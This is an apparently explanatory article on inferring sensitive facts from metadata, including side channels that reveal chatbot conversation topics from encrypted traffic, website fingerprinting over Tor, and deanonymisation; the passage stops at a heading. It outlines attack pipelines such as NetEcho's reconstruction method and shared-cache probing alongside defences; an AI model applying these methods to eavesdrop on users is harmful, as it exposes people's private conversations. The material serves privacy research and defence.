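# How language models infer sensitive facts from metadata, writing and behaviour

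## Metadata, inference and what encryption protects

An observer can often work out a personal fact from data that does not state it. The hours when someone posts can suggest their time zone, and the wording of a complaint about the buses can reveal their city. Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as their home town, age, beliefs or an illness. Deanonymisation means finding the real identity behind anonymous data or pseudonymous data, which carries a stable name other than the person's own. Skilled people could do both long before language models existed, but the models have made the work much easier. Chatbots have also created a new source of private conversations for eavesdroppers to target.

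A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It writes an answer by predicting one token after another. A language model agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as web search. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a written description of an unnamed person. The agent searched the web, compared candidates and either proposed a name or abstained. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) instead studied a chatbot's own encrypted traffic. They recorded the traffic of its answers and trained classifiers to guess the topic of the user's question.

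### Metadata and content

Metadata is data about a communication or activity, as opposed to its content. In a phone call, the content is what the two people say, and the metadata includes their numbers, the time and the length of the call. The distinction is not always clear. A web address looks like metadata because it routes a request, but it can also reveal exactly what someone is reading.

A second distinction, between observation and inference, matters more for privacy. Barnes, Schneier and colleagues (2015) drew it in *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, which they wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass interception. Observation is information an eavesdropper takes directly from a communication, and inference is information he derives by analysing what he took. In their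 example, the eavesdropper makes an inference without breaking the encryption. If he knows the sizes of the files that make up each page of a website, he can compare them with the volume of encrypted data flowing to a visitor to work out which page the visitor opened. They concluded that encryption generally stops observation of content but gives "less complete protection against inference".

They also thought protocol designers could do little about it. Most useful inference comes from correlation, where the eavesdropper combines network data with an outside source, such as a database that maps internet addresses to places or a social media profile the person wrote voluntarily. No change to an encryption protocol removes those sources.

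In *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that EU law forbids governments from making providers keep everyone's traffic and location data as a general precaution. It allowed time-limited exceptions, including for serious threats to national security. The court reasoned that such data can reveal sexual orientation, political and religious beliefs and state of health, and that a profile built from it is "no less sensitive" than the content of the communications.

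Writing samples and behavioural records belong with metadata because they too reveal more than their explicit content, and because analysts treat them in much the same way, by collecting many weak signals and seeing which person or fact fits them all. They are not metadata in the strict sense, since a forum post is content that its author published on purpose and a phone's location history records an activity directly.

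### What TLS hides

Traffic between a device and a website or chatbot usually travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) specifies the current version. The device first sends a message proposing cryptographic settings, normally with its half of a key exchange, and the server replies with the other half. Both sides can then compute the same secret keys, but an eavesdropper who has both messages cannot. From then on, the two sides encrypt what they send, including the certificate the server uses to prove its identity, and divide the data into records, protecting each one separately.

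Even when traffic is encrypted, the network needs to see the internet addresses and port numbers of both ends to deliver it. In ordinary TLS 1.3, the opening message also names the website in plain text. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call this name perhaps the most sensitive item the protocol leaves unencrypted. Their extension, which became a proposed standard in March 2026, encrypts the device's real opening message and places it inside an outer one filled with harmless values. An observer then learns which hosting provider the device contacted, but not which of the provider's sites. The observer still learns the name if the device looks up the site's address in plain text beforehand, or if the site has an internet address to itself.

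Length and timing are the other leak, and the one that matters most for chatbots. The 2018 specification is blunt that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". McDonald and Bar Or write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the ciphertext is the scrambled data and C is a small constant. A longer message makes a longer record, byte for byte. Chatbots usually send their answers in pieces as the model produces them, so the sequence of record sizes and the gaps between them carry a trace of the answer. Security researchers call an unintended signal of this kind a side channel. Nothing in the cryptography has failed when someone reads it.

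As a remedy, the protocol lets an application pad its records with meaningless bytes or send records that contain only padding. The padding is encrypted, so an eavesdropper cannot directly tell it from content. But TLS leaves the decision to each application, and Rescorla warned that robust defences would probably slow connections down and increase traffic. He added that traffic analysis is easiest where the possible messages are few, as with a video service whose catalogue is fixed, because each film can be identified by its size. The RFC Editor announced a replacement for the 2018 text in July 2026 (*RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). The protocol is still version 1.3, and the draft of the new text circulated by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2024) kept the sentence about length.

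### What end-to-end encryption adds

TLS protects data on its way to a server, which then decrypts it, so a company that relays messages under TLS alone can read them. End-to-end encryption prevents this by leaving the keys only with the people who are talking. Knodel (2023), in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, an IETF draft that expired without becoming a standard, calls a system confidential if only the sender and the intended recipients can read the message. In *About end-to-end encryption*, WhatsApp promises customers that it cannot see the content of their messages or listen to their calls.

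The relaying company still handles a good deal of metadata. Knodel lists internet addresses, user identifiers, group memberships, and the date, time and size of messages, and adds that the company can easily work out from these when two people first made contact and how often they have talked since. The draft says that metadata "is often as sensitive as message content", but lists hiding it as a desirable feature, not a required one. A messaging service can therefore fully meet the definition while its operator still knows who belongs to which group.

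End-to-end encryption in this sense changes little for a chatbot, because the company that runs the model is one of the two ends of the conversation, and its servers ordinarily need the unencrypted text to reply. TLS hides the text from outsiders, but they can still see the lengths and timings of the encrypted traffic. The user's only protections from the company itself are its policies and the law.

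### Four assumptions

Much everyday thinking about privacy rests on four beliefs, which people rarely state outright.

1. Encrypting the content of a communication hides what matters about it.
2. A pseudonym protects anyone who does not name themselves.
3. Text with the names removed is anonymous.
4. Scattered public facts are safe because collecting them costs too much.

Someone who posts under an invented name for ten years assumes that nobody would go to the trouble of unmasking them, not that it is impossible. Lermen and colleagues call this the average user's implicit threat model. A similar belief about scattered facts relies on practical obscurity, the protection that public facts have when they are too dispersed and costly to collect. Courts have at times given this protection legal weight. Both beliefs depend on the cost of the work, so they can be sound for decades and then become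 unsound when labour gets cheaper, even if no new information about anyone has come to light.

The beliefs about encryption and removing names are different, because people who hold them think the information is not there at all. If an encrypted stream or a redacted transcript does carry the information, the belief was wrong before language models existed, and the models only make the error easier to exploit. Lermen and colleagues see their results mostly as a matter of cost, and a skilled investigator would also recognise the signals their system uses.

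### Sweeney's early warning

By 2000 there was evidence that removing names from tables of personal data was not enough to protect people's identities. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million out of 248 million) had a combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth that nobody else shared. The share was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

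Sweeney calculated that sex, postcode and date of birth could combine in 365,000 ways among the voters of Cambridge, Massachusetts (2 sexes, 5 postcodes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years). The city had 54,805 voters, so there were more than six combinations for each voter, and most voters would share theirs with nobody. Sweeney called such a set of fields a quasi-identifier, meaning that the fields together identify one person, or nearly one, though no single field does.

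To name someone who is unique in an anonymous table, an attacker needs a second table that lists the same fields beside names. Sweeney bought one, the Cambridge voter list, for twenty dollars. At the time, 44 states had laws requiring the collection of hospital data, and many gave copies to researchers or sold them to industry. These collections often included a patient's postcode, birth date and sex alongside the diagnosis, but no name, so anyone could join them to the voter list. According to *How unique am I?*, a page from her own AboutMyInfo project, Sweeney's earliest case involved the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

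Sweeney's 87% estimates how many people were likely to be unique. She worked from summary tables, which give head counts by area and age band, and did not single out individuals. Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. People who quote the older number seldom mention this much lower one, but a release that exposes 63% of its subjects is still not anonymous.

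Sweeney's method needed structured data, such as a table with a column for date of birth. So did its successors, including the well-known matching of anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Forum posts are unstructured text, and Lermen and colleagues say this is why pseudonymous accounts were hard to identify for so long. An attacker needed either structured data or a skilled investigator who could spend hours on the task. A language model can read the posts and extract the structured data from them.

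### Precision, recall and base rate

Studies of inference report success in several ways, and some of the most impressive-sounding figures are poor guides to how a method would perform outside the laboratory. Three quantities matter most. Recall is the share of the people or items sought that the method correctly finds. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the whole population examined.

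Suppose an eavesdropper wants to find conversations on one topic. Write π for the base rate, r for the recall and f for the false positive rate, which is the share of the other conversations that the method flags by mistake. Among N conversations, πN concern the topic and the method flags πrN of them. The remaining (1−π)N do not concern it, and the method flags (1−π)fN of those. Precision is the first count of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

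precision = πr / (πr + (1−π)f)

Now take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 concern the topic, so that π is 0.01%. The method has a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, which sounds excellent. It finds 20 of the 100. It also flags about 100 of the other 999,900, and precision comes to about 17%. Five alarms in six are false. Everything then hangs on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
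| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 20 | about 100 | about 17% |
| 0.001% | 20 | about 10 | about 67% |
| 0.0001% | 20 | about 1 | about 95% |

Better recall helps much less. If the method with the 0.01% rate found all 100 conversations instead of 20, its precision would rise only to about 50%. A higher base rate helps far more. If one conversation in a hundred concerned the topic, the same method would reach about 95% precision with the same 20% recall. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless for rare targets, because a program that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time in this example.

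False positive rates this low are also hard to measure. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 background conversations for each one on the target topic, almost exactly the ratio above, and reported 100% precision at 5–20% recall for 17 of the 28 models they tested. They had 11,716 background questions. By a standard rule of thumb, if n trials produce no false alarms, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Even with no false alarms on all those questions, the false positive rate could therefore be as high as 0.026%. At that rate, the worked example gives some 256 false alarms and a precision of about 7%. The true figure may well be far better, but a test of that size is too small to show it.

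Lermen and colleagues point out that when an attacker tries to deanonymise an account that probably has no match among the candidates, any name the attacker puts forward is probably wrong. In most of their experiments every account has a match, which they describe as the best case for the attacker. They test separately what happens when some accounts have no match.

The precision an observer needs depends on what he does next. An investigator who can check each alarm by hand might be content with 17%, since he has cut a million conversations down to 120 and one in six of those is what he wants. But the other hundred people have come under suspicion for a conversation they never had.

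## Chatbot conversations seen through encrypted traffic

Most chatbots stream their answers one token or a small group of tokens at a time, so the user can start reading before the model has finished. TLS leaves record lengths visible, so someone watching the connection can usually see the size and arrival time of each piece of the answer.

Cloudflare's March 2024 post *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a model answers a request for some facts about Portugal. The first packet is 95 bytes long and carries the four-letter token "Port". The second carries "ug" and is 93 bytes long. The wrapping around each token takes up 91 bytes, so anyone watching the traffic can subtract 91 from the size of each packet to get the length of every token in the answer.

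The gaps between packets also carry information, because the model takes longer to generate some tokens than others. The eavesdropper can learn about the question from the encrypted answer, because an answer about money laundering law typically differs in length and vocabulary from one about where to see rainbows.

Leaks of this sort are inevitable only as long as providers put speed first. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) treats them as inevitable by-products of designing for efficiency, but a server could reveal much less to an observer by holding the answer back until it was complete, or by sending records of one fixed size at a fixed rate. Users would then wait longer, or the provider would send far more data.

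### Side channels published in 2024

The first attacks used token lengths. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University worked these out from packet sizes and trained a language model to propose sentences that fitted the sequence. A great many sentences fit any one sequence, so the method depends on knowing the chatbot's habitual phrasing. The researchers report that, in ideal conditions, it reconstructed 29% of answers and found the topic of 55%. Cloudflare ran their code and got the same results on the researchers' examples, but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other answers and other models. Cloudflare also points out that the eavesdropper cannot check a guess against the truth, and so cannot tell a nearly perfect sentence from one with only the conjunctions right.

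Speculative decoding, which speeds up inference, leaks information through a second channel. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the tokens it accepts. Predictable text is accepted in long runs and surprising text in short ones, so the timing of the packets depends on the text. McDonald and Bar Or report that Carlini and Nasr measured these differences over a network and used them to tell prompts apart. An attacker who also sent queries could sometimes recover sensitive information. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites another group whose classifiers recovered about 70% of conversation topics from the packet bursts alone.

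A cruder signal is the total time an answer takes, which is roughly proportional to the number of tokens in it. The same passage may need many more tokens in one language than in another, so the time a translation takes can reveal the target language. Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie showed this, and found that timing can also reveal which class a model assigns to an item when it writes more for some classes than for others.

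The last channel requires no eavesdropping, so TLS doesn't protect against it. The attacker is an ordinary customer who times his own requests. To save work, providers cache the results of processing recent prompts, so a new prompt that begins the same way runs faster. If customers share that cache, one of them can send a prompt, get an unusually quick reply and conclude that somebody else recently sent the same opening. Gu, Li and colleagues ran statistical tests on commercial APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a model, and detected caches shared between users and organisations at seven providers, including OpenAI. The attacker has to guess the text before he can test for it, so this channel is probably better for confirming a suspicion than for reading a stranger's conversation.

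### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or studied whether an eavesdropper could tell if a conversation was about one chosen topic, which is easier than reconstructing its text. The eavesdropper might work at an internet provider or a government agency, or be on the same café Wi-Fi. Identifying the topic would be enough for a government that wants a list of people who asked about protests.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their topic. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 phrasings of the question and sent each one 100 times to every service they tested, varying the spacing slightly so that stored results would not distort the timing. They also sent 11,716 background questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, once each. For every answer, they recorded the sequence of TLS record sizes and the sequence of times between records.

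They then trained three kinds of classifier separately for each service. LightGBM builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. The second, a recurrent neural network called an LSTM, reads the sequences in order. The third adapts DistilBERT, a small, older language model. McDonald and Bar Or sorted sizes and gaps into 50 bands each and gave DistilBERT one symbol per band, so its input consisted of measurements and contained no words. All three classifiers are far smaller than the chatbots. In this experiment the large language model is the source of the leak, and the inference is ordinary pattern recognition that was already available years earlier.

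McDonald and Bar Or tested the classifiers on 20 phrasings that were not in the training data. They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall and reaches 100% only when every target conversation ranks above all the background conversations. The tests covered 28 models from 11 providers. In the paper's results table, 17 models had a best score above 97%, and 13 of those reached 98% or more. The paper's text puts 17 models above 98%, which does not match the table. The table below lists some of the models, with the precision that McDonald and Bar Or projected if there were 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation.

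| Service | AUPRC | Tokens per message | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.1% | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 6.0 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 17.7 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
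| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 55.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 2.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Precision in this table tends to be either 100% or very low, with little in between, and the size of the test explains why. If a classifier raises one false alarm among n background questions, its projected precision at 50% recall is

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/n)

which comes to 10.5% when n is about 2,340. That is a fifth of the 11,716 background questions, so the test sets seem to have held about that many. An entry of 100% then means that the classifier raised no false alarms among some 2,340 questions, and 10.5% means that it raised one. With so few questions, the true false positive rate behind a "100%" could be as high as 0.13%, five times the ceiling for the full 11,716, and precision at 20% recall as low as 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or do warn that the figures are projections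 and ask for a conservative reading. The experiment does show that the traffic carries a strong signal about the topic.

Packet sizes were more informative than timing. On Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and only 64% from timing alone. Scores depended on both the model and the company hosting it. Those for GPT-4o mini were 98.6% when OpenAI served it and 93.4% when Microsoft did. Increasing the randomness of the model's answers made no statistically significant difference. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o served by Microsoft, scores rose steadily as McDonald and Bar Or trained the classifiers on more of the data, which is why they call their results a lower bound.

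Performance is also likely to be worse outside the laboratory, where traffic is more varied and noisier than traffic recorded on rented cloud machines. The study covered only one topic, and only single questions rather than long conversations. The background questions, a random sample from Quora, also made the test easier because they probably included few that resemble the target, such as whether tax evasion is a crime or what happens to people who handle stolen goods. A classifier could do very well by recognising short answers about criminal law, and nobody has shown that it would avoid flagging these similar questions.

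After the disclosure, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the method in a real attack. This is weak evidence that nobody had, because someone who only records traffic leaves nothing for a victim or a provider to find.

### NetEcho and the services with defences in place

Zhang and colleagues, who published their study about a week before Whisper Leak, had a more ambitious aim. They wanted to recover both the user's question and the chatbot's answer from services that already had some protection.

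Zhang and colleagues first surveyed how companies deploy chatbots and sorted the results into seven scenarios. Only one, the web chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves, had full defences. These chatbots combine several tokens in a packet and pad it, so an observer sees only blocks of several thousand bytes. The same companies' APIs grouped tokens, but the researchers found no padding. Their most useful finding is that companies that build a chatbot on someone else's model can lose the provider's protection. The provider may group or pad its messages, but the company's website software unpacks them and sends the text to the user one token at a time, so someone on the user's Wi-Fi can see the length of every token.

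In the six exposed scenarios, a small trained LSTM sorted conversations into ten topics, which were either ten possible diagnoses in medical cases or ten kinds of contract clause. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right on 98% of medical and 93% of legal conversations with DeepSeek's web chatbot, and on 73% and 81% with OpenAI's GPT-4o API, where grouping obscured the lengths. Every conversation in the test belonged to one of the ten topics, so these accuracies don't measure how well the classifier would find a rare conversation among unrelated traffic.

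The full method adds language models to this, and it has four stages.

1. The attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer and stores his conversations together with their traffic.
2. Given a victim's traffic, a trained model picks out the stored conversations whose traffic looks most similar.
3. One language model writes an answer that resembles those examples and fits the observed lengths, and another proposes the question that might have produced it.
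4. The attacker puts the proposed question to the application, checks whether the new traffic is closer to the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues use a language model to reconstruct chatbot conversations from encrypted traffic, as the Ben-Gurion system did in 2024, but with much better models and including the user's question. They report that the method recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation and succeeds on 95% of conversations. Processing 1,200 conversations took $55 in API fees and roughly 150 GPU hours.

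"Information" here means similarity to the original text, measured by characters, shared words and meaning. "Success" means an average similarity of at least 50%. The stored conversations retrieved in the second stage are already very similar to the victim's before a language model generates any text. On the medical data, the retrieved questions scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, and the full method scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Averaged over all three measures and over both questions and answers, the retrieved conversations scored about 0.69 on the medical data and 0.52 on the legal data, so retrieval alone would meet the 50% threshold on average.

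The medical questions all came from one template, a list of symptoms with a request to choose a diagnosis. Two patients' questions can be 94% alike and differ in the symptom a patient would want to keep private, so text similarity does not measure whether the method recovered that symptom.

Reconstruction improved on retrieval for some services. For answers about contract clauses, character-level similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.90 on DeepSeek's chatbot, and to 0.94 on a model that the researchers ran themselves, where the attacker could write with an identical model. On the GPT-4o API it reached only 0.49, and similarity of meaning was slightly lower than for the retrieved examples. Grouping two tokens in each message made reconstruction much harder, though the topic still leaked.

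In a larger test with 100 kinds of clause and 80,000 stored conversations, the classifier still identified the right kind 92% of the time for a web chatbot built on GPT and 80% of the time for the API. The conversations cost $1,000 to collect. The attacker needs to know what sort of application the victim is using and to have collected similar conversations from it, which is plausible for a medical or legal service with a narrow purpose but would be much harder for a general chatbot, where people talk about anything.

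### Padding, batching and injected packets

Three defences can make the traffic less revealing while the answer still streams. Random padding adds a string of random length to each message. Batching sends several tokens together. Packet injection mixes fake messages with real ones. McDonald and Bar Or measured or simulated all three on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because the defences worked less well on it than on other models. Zhang and colleagues simulated padding and fake packets against their own topic classifier.

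| Defence | AUPRC before and after, McDonald and Bar Or | Ten-topic accuracy, Zhang and colleagues | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | 97.5% to 92.9% | Falls to about 11% (chance is 10%) for GPT-4o, but only to 54–73% for DeepSeek | A little extra data |
| Batching, five tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% | Not simulated | Text appears in lumps, with a short wait for each |
| Injected packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Hardly changes for DeepSeek and GPT-4o with 20% extra packets; 12–39% when fake packets equal real ones | Two to three times the traffic in McDonald and Bar Or's version |

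Padding hides message lengths but not timing. It is nearly sufficient for GPT-4o, whose timing gave the classifier almost no information, but not for DeepSeek, whose models produce one to three tokens at a time in a pattern that depends on the text. Batching was more effective on most other models than on GPT-4o mini, and McDonald and Bar Or judge that batches of five or more tokens remove most of the risk. Alibaba's Qwen models already batched about 4.4 tokens per message, but the classifier still reached 100% projected precision on them at 20% recall. By the same measure, Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which sent about 55 tokens per message, revealed almost nothing.

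Injection had the most variable effect. It lowered the size-only score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. McDonald and Bar Or prefer injection to sending packets at a constant rate because it does not delay real tokens, and they assume providers care more about speed than bandwidth.

The paper concludes that padding probably removes the practical risk, although the score falls only from 97.5% to 92.9%. The high-precision results suggest why such a small drop could matter. Every service scoring above 97% kept its projected 100% precision at 20% recall, while every service scoring 93.4% or lower had fallen to 4% or less by 10% recall. An eavesdropper looking for rare conversations depends on the few cases where the classifier is most certain, and a small loss in the overall score can eliminate those cases.

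The evidence for that conclusion is thin, though. The difference between 100% and 2.3% at 10% recall is a single false alarm in a test of the size calculated above. The padding experiment also used newly collected traffic. In the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on the same service without padding, which is lower than its score with padding in the second experiment. The two collections may have had different proportions of target and background questions, which would affect AUPRC, so the relevant comparison is within the second experiment. Still, changing the data shifted the score about as much as padding did.

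### What the providers changed

After hearing from the Ben-Gurion researchers, Cloudflare acted first, adding random padding in March 2024 to every streamed message from its own model-hosting service. It also added padding in its gateway, which relays requests to other companies' models, so customers who use the gateway get padded messages whether or not the model's provider adds padding.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. The paper lists only those four companies as having deployed protections. It omits Anthropic, Google and Amazon, although Anthropic and Google already used batching and padding in their own web chatbots. Other providers, which the paper does not name, declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to contact them.

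OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text to each streamed message. Microsoft copied it for the models it hosts on Azure, its cloud service, and Mistral uses a similar one. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for programmers, the padding is on by default and adds a small overhead. Developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they "trust the network links" between their application and OpenAI. McDonald and Bar Or report that they tested the Azure fix directly and no longer consider the attack a practical risk there. Both work for Microsoft, so the company is assessing its own fix, but they also published the remaining 92.9% figure.

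These changes make part of the NetEcho survey out of date. Zhang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare claimed to pad its API traffic, which suggests that they recorded OpenAI's API before it added padding or did not notice the padding. In their simulation, padding cut topic recovery from GPT-4o's API to roughly chance. It would not protect people using a third party's chatbot if that chatbot's website removes the padding and streams the text token by token. The companies running such chatbots have to fix their own software, and Zhang and colleagues found that common web frameworks offered no support for doing so.

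McDonald and Bar Or suggest that users keep sensitive subjects off untrusted networks, choose a provider that has deployed a defence, turn off streaming where the service allows it, and use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company. A VPN hides from the café's Wi-Fi which chatbot someone is using. It does not by itself disguise the size and timing of the traffic, and the VPN company can see what the café could have seen without it.

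### Findings from 2026

A benchmark from September 2026 helps to explain why hiding one traffic feature gives only partial protection. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories such as summarising, writing code and mathematical reasoning. They sent each prompt 100 times to each of ten open models running on their own server, and recorded the resulting 60,000 conversations. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on conversations from 48 of the prompts and tested it on those from the other 12.

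Random guessing would pick the right category 16.7% of the time. Using only the size of the user's request raised this to 51.7%, because a request to summarise a text has to include the text. Pouryousef and colleagues considered this a shortcut, since anyone can make a request longer without changing its meaning, so they discarded the request traffic. The classifiers were right 67.4% of the time using only the answer traffic. The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, but the results in the body give the lower number. Code and mathematics were the hardest categories to tell apart because their answers arrive at a similar rhythm.

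The researchers then removed one family of features at a time and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 59.0% without packet sizes and to 60.1% without timing. Removing the total volume of traffic made no difference. Sizes and timing evidently carry much of the same information, so a defence that perfectly hid only one of them would leave most of the signal.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents, each sending requests to a model. A classifier given the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model identified which of ten kinds of job the team was doing, such as bug fixing, contract analysis or clinical reasoning, about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on whether the agents talked to each other directly or through a central planner. When the researchers removed all information about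 size, the classifier was still right 54% to 59% of the time from the order and timing of the work, so padding every message would not hide what such a team is doing. However, a classifier trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams without one, or the reverse, was right only 52% of the time.

Like the NetEcho topic test, the benchmark is a closed world, because every conversation belongs to one of six categories. Each category has only ten prompts, so it is also unclear how far the results extend to the range of things people ask. The models ran on the researchers' own server, so the test measures what an undefended service leaks. Pouryousef and colleagues left padding and batching for future work. They tested only measures with less overhead, and only against attempts to identify which model was answering. Rewording the user's prompt cut the accuracy of that identification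 from 93.2% to 69.5%, and varying the randomness of the answers cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

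## Web and app traffic classified by pretrained models

The packet sizes and timing that reveal the topic of a chatbot conversation can also show which web page someone has opened. Most pages have their own mix of images, scripts and text, so an observer can record visits to a page and compare a stranger's traffic with the recordings. Researchers call this website fingerprinting. Apps also produce recognisable traffic, and network operators have long sorted traffic by app to manage their networks and look for malware.

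### Fingerprinting over Tor

The longest-running dispute about whether fingerprinting works outside the laboratory concerns Tor, a network of mostly volunteer-run relays that hides who is visiting which website. Traffic normally passes through three relays. The operator of the first, the guard relay, can see the user's internet address but not the destination, and the operator of the last, the exit relay, can see the destination but not the user's address. Tor also packs traffic into cells of about 512 bytes, so it already hides the packet sizes that chatbot providers now disguise with padding. The user's internet provider and the guard's operator can still see the direction, number and timing of the cells.

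An attacker uses Tor to repeatedly visit the pages he wants to monitor, records the traffic and trains a classifier on it. An open-world test also includes visits to other pages, which the classifier has to reject. Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network from 2018, uses only the direction of each cell. On a standard open-world laboratory dataset, it finds 94% of the monitored visits, with 95% precision when visits to other pages are ten times as common.

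Sceptics point out that automated browsers generated this data by opening one page at a time, so each recording starts and stops with the page. Real people keep several tabs open and run other programs. Cherubin and colleagues therefore used the traffic of real Tor users. They trained a classifier at an exit relay, where the destinations are visible, and tested it at a guard relay. Accuracy was much lower than in the laboratory, and they found the attack effective only when the list of monitored sites was short.

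Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, argue that this design put the attacker at a disadvantage. An exit relay exposes only a site's domain, so all its pages had to share one label even though their traffic differs. The same visit also looks different at the network's entry and exit. They ran their own guard relay and collected real users' traffic as the background, without storing addresses or trying to identify destinations. They generated the visits to 103 monitored pages themselves, from computers in different countries. When they trained Deep Fingerprinting on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada, it found 92.2% of the monitored visits with 95.6% precision, again with ten other visits for each monitored one.

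Two newer methods, Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes, had slightly outscored Deep Fingerprinting on the laboratory data, but found 3.1% and 0.4% of the monitored visits in the test across countries. The laboratory tests had given a roughly accurate estimate of the best attack's performance but misidentified which attack was best. Both newer methods rely heavily on timing, which varies with the network. Their scores recovered to about 96% when the training data included both countries.

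Precision still depends on how common monitored visits are. Deep Fingerprinting's precision was 98.7% when monitored and other visits were equally common and 95.6% when other visits outnumbered monitored ones ten to one, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.34%. At that rate, precision falls to about 73% at a hundred to one and 21% at a thousand to one. An attacker can require more certainty before flagging a visit, but will then miss more monitored visits. The monitored visits were also still artificial, since the researchers' own machines made them one page at a time.

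Tor's Conflux feature now often splits a page's traffic between two routes. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a guard that sees one route identifies 52% of monitored visits, but Shadbeh and colleagues calculate that a guard with a fast enough connection to attract most of the traffic would identify 88%. Conflux does not hinder the user's internet provider, which sees both routes.

### Ordinary websites

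Outside Tor, an attacker can also see packet sizes. In *STAR*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed the need to record traffic from each target site. They crawled websites and listed each file's size, the length of its web address and the version of the web protocol used to send it. They then trained two neural networks on 150,000 matched examples to give a site's traffic and its list of files similar numerical descriptions. The system chose the right site 87.9% of the time when given traffic from 1,600 sites that were not in the training data.

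The classifier does not need the site's name, so encrypting the opening TLS message and the address lookup would not stop it. In an open-world test with millions of other visits, it ranked a visit to a monitored site above an unrelated visit about 96% of the time. That can still mean many false alarms for a site that few people visit.

*DoHFuse* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only encrypted address look-ups. It performs very poorly on sites that trigger just one or two look-ups.

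### Pretraining on packets

Labelled traffic is much harder to collect than unlabelled traffic, which is plentiful. Language researchers had faced the same problem with text. BERT, a 2018 language model, learned from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. Others could then adapt it to a particular task with a modest number of labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning.

*ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to packets. It sorted packets into flows (the two-way exchanges between one program and one server) and divided each flow into bursts of packets travelling in the same direction. It then wrote out the bytes of each burst and treated every pair of neighbouring bytes as a word, which gave a vocabulary of 65,536 possible words.

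Lin and colleagues pretrained their model on about 30 gigabytes of unlabelled traffic. It learned to predict a hidden 15% of the byte pairs and to judge whether two half-bursts came from the same burst. They then fine-tuned it to label a packet or a flow with the app, type of service, malware or website that produced it. On a set of 120 websites using TLS 1.3, they reported an F1 score of 97.4%, ten points above the best earlier method. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

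In *TrafficLLM*, Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead started from open general-purpose language models such as Llama 2. They turned each packet into a text list of field names and values, preceded by a written instruction. They also added common field names and values to the models' vocabulary, which halved the length of the input. The models first learned to identify the task from the instruction, then to match traffic to the labels for that task. On Tor traffic, they distinguished 100 websites with an F1 score of 93.7% and eight kinds of activity with an F1 score of 98.1%. Without the traffic training, the models produced labels more or less at random.

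### Why the scores were too high

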